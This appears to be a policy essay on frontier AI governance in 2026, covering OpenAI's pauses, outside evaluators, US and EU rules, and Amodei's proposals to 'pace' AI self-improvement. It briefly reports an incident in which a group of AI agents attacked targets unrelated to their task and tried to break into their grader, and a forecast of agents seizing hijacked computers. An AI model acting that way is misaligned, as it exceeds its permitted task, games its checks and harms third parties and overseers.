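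A safety case is only as good as its list of ways things could go wrong. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, calls rigorous safety cases an aspiration and says it is hard to make them as strong for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

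OpenAI's rule for ending its restrictions is vaguer than its rule for starting them. OpenAI will keep frontier training off the live internet until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company hasn't described those improvements. Without that detail, OpenAI could lift the restriction too early under commercial pressure or keep it longer than needed.

#### Who checks OpenAI?

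Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's top management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. None of these people is a complete outsider. In November 2026 the company therefore signed agreements with four independent organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

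- Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers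 when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions.

A court may provide a tougher check than an invited evaluator, because a state that sues can demand documents a company would rather not share. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But a lawsuit deals with events that have already happened, and the threat of one may make staff more careful about what they write down.

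### What governments have done

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department suspended access to two Anthropic models, and it reversed the decision within weeks. The reversal shows that the department could undo its decision, but it is evidence of learning only if new information about the models caused it. If lobbying caused it, other developers will have learned mainly that they can negotiate a suspension.

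The European Union has postponed the AI Act's main duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, by more than a year. It did so because the technical standards companies needed for compliance weren't ready, not because it had found these uses safer than expected. Companies can keep using AI to screen job applicants in the meantime, so postponing the rules doesn't keep the EU's options open the way delaying a release would. The Act's separate duties for frontier models have applied since August 2025.

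Some laws require regulators to review the rules on a schedule. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2027, a state department must recommend every year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. This helps because better training methods will make the computing threshold obsolete, though the legislature still has to act on the advice.

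In Europe, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do or new connections to other software increase the risk. This second duty matters because a lot can happen in six months. OpenAI paused twice between August and October alone. The company wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules, and is due to revise it as those rules change.

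The US federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee make sure problems are fixed.

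The accord should produce new evidence, but it has no clear trigger for holding back a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also creates no common auditor and no single testing method. If companies choose both the auditor and the test, the public may learn little from a clean audit and may not be able to compare it with another. In a policy statement, OpenAI now goes beyond the accord by calling for mandatory national rules based on capability and supporting four Californian bills, including one on standards for AI auditors.

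### Proposals to slow the frontier

More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies have signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan respond for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They are unsure how close or how dangerous full automation is, so they recommend preparing now with policies that would do little harm if the fears prove exaggerated.

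They call such policies "low-regret", but a small downside if the risk is exaggerated limits only one kind of regret. If the danger is real, society would greatly regret a policy that achieved nothing. Preparation therefore has to make a later slowdown possible, for example by giving officials a way to verify what developers are doing. It is then like the ASL-3 safeguards, where a small downside is worth accepting even if the probability of danger is low.

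#### Amodei's change of mind

In August 2026, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said it didn't need a pause like OpenAI's as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In September its head, Dario Amodei, wanted the whole industry to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack showed how badly a group of agents could behave. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them.

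These positions are compatible if Anthropic's own safeguards were sound and the industry's weren't, but Amodei rejects that explanation and argues that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This warning is unusually specific, and at least part of it can be checked by September 2027, though a slowdown before then would make an uneventful year harder to interpret.

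Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A pause is more valuable when it is more likely to reveal a danger, so it can be a mistake at one time and right a few years later even if the risk is the same. Amodei's estimate of what researchers would find is still a guess. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he offers no way to tell halfway through whether the time is being used well.

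The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the co-founder's plan: place outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, set common limits among democracies, and attempt an agreement with authoritarian governments. Because laws take time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel published in November, turned this into principles for a law and added risk assessments, mandatory testing and a speed limit on self-improvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess a frontier model when they started training it or using it internally, as well as before its release, and regulators could block any of these steps. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much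 more capable model to help build its successors, except in safety work.

The day the sequel appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The table compares the two plans and lists Amodei's waiting period and capability thresholds separately.

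| | Trigger | New evidence | Way back | Check on bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | A much more capable model | Study of the model for 60 to 90 days | Ends unless an agency extends it | Agency and embedded evaluators |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Capability rises without matching safety; no levels set | Mandatory tests and audits | Developer improves safety | An agency sets the levels |
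| Altman and Brockman's limits | Capability reaches an agreed limit | Perplexity and other evaluations | Developer shows adequate safeguards | Developers would have to agree on the limits |

Amodei's waiting period comes closest to meeting all four tests. It starts automatically, so nobody has to first prove that a model is dangerous, and ends automatically unless an agency finds a reason to extend it. Its weak point is the phrase "much more capable", because a developer could release improvements in small steps and argue that none was large enough to count.

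#### The trouble with perplexity

Perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggests, avoids such arguments because it is a number. If a model gives the correct next words a geometric average probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he argues that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI had to pause in August.

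Kaplan works for a competitor, but OpenAI's chief scientist has conceded much the same point as his first objection, so accepting it doesn't require trust in Anthropic. Perplexity may still be useful evidence, even if it is a poor trigger. OpenAI has published figures for its models over time, and a sudden jump in them would give outsiders a reason to ask questions.

### The case against pacing

The most common objection is that these rules would protect the companies that are already ahead. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam complains that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. He adds that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, by contrast, wants regulation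 but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was in the lead when its head asked everyone to slow down.

How far a rule favours large companies depends on whether its costs are fixed or proportional to spending. If monitoring adds 20% to every company's computing bill, it doesn't change the balance much. A fixed cost of $50 million for lawyers and evaluators is 0.5% of a $10 billion budget but 10% of a $500 million one. Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, which protects small start-ups until they reach the frontier and face the full cost. The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind have backed his first essay. Their support makes it less likely that the plan would benefit Anthropic alone, but it doesn't answer the charge that the plan would benefit the leading companies as a group.

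A proposer's motives are a poor test of a proposal that gives power to someone else. An agency that could block Anthropic's next model would restrain Anthropic, whatever the company's CEO hoped to gain. Doubts about motives are a much stronger objection to voluntary standards, which the companies would write and interpret themselves.

The second objection is that China would catch up. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Concern about China is also one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a complete pause, and he wants tighter controls on the export of advanced chips to China.

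Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and put general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of that lead if China kept its pace. A permanent waiting period before each new model can be used in capability research could slow development more. If a company finished a frontier model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep the newest one out of that research about half the time, compared with 8% for Anthropic's current 14-day wait. The slowdown would be smaller than these percentages because the company could keep using the older model in the meantime.

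One company's restraint also does little to slow its American rivals. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's delay does meet the test of being reversible, because the company describes its measures as experiments and will extend the delay if the work isn't finished by January. But Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic alone will judge whether the work is finished.

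Export controls may protect the American lead but make Amodei's third step harder. According to Alberto, China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. A government that sees a safety agreement that way has little reason to let foreigners verify what its companies are doing. Narrower cooperation may be easier, and Amodei welcomes a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents.

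Other critics think pacing is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The ban would be permanent, so it would stay in place even if someone found a safe method. That would be a serious flaw if society could survive the harm. But for someone who thinks extinction is the likely result, the benefits lost to a mistaken ban may be worth giving up, though the ban would work only if other countries adopted it too.

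The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they would constrain an uncooperative company, because any developer could write a risk report that met the rules and revealed little. He observes that Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and another that it actually works by. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but thezvi points out that Amodei doesn't explain what evidence would convince him.
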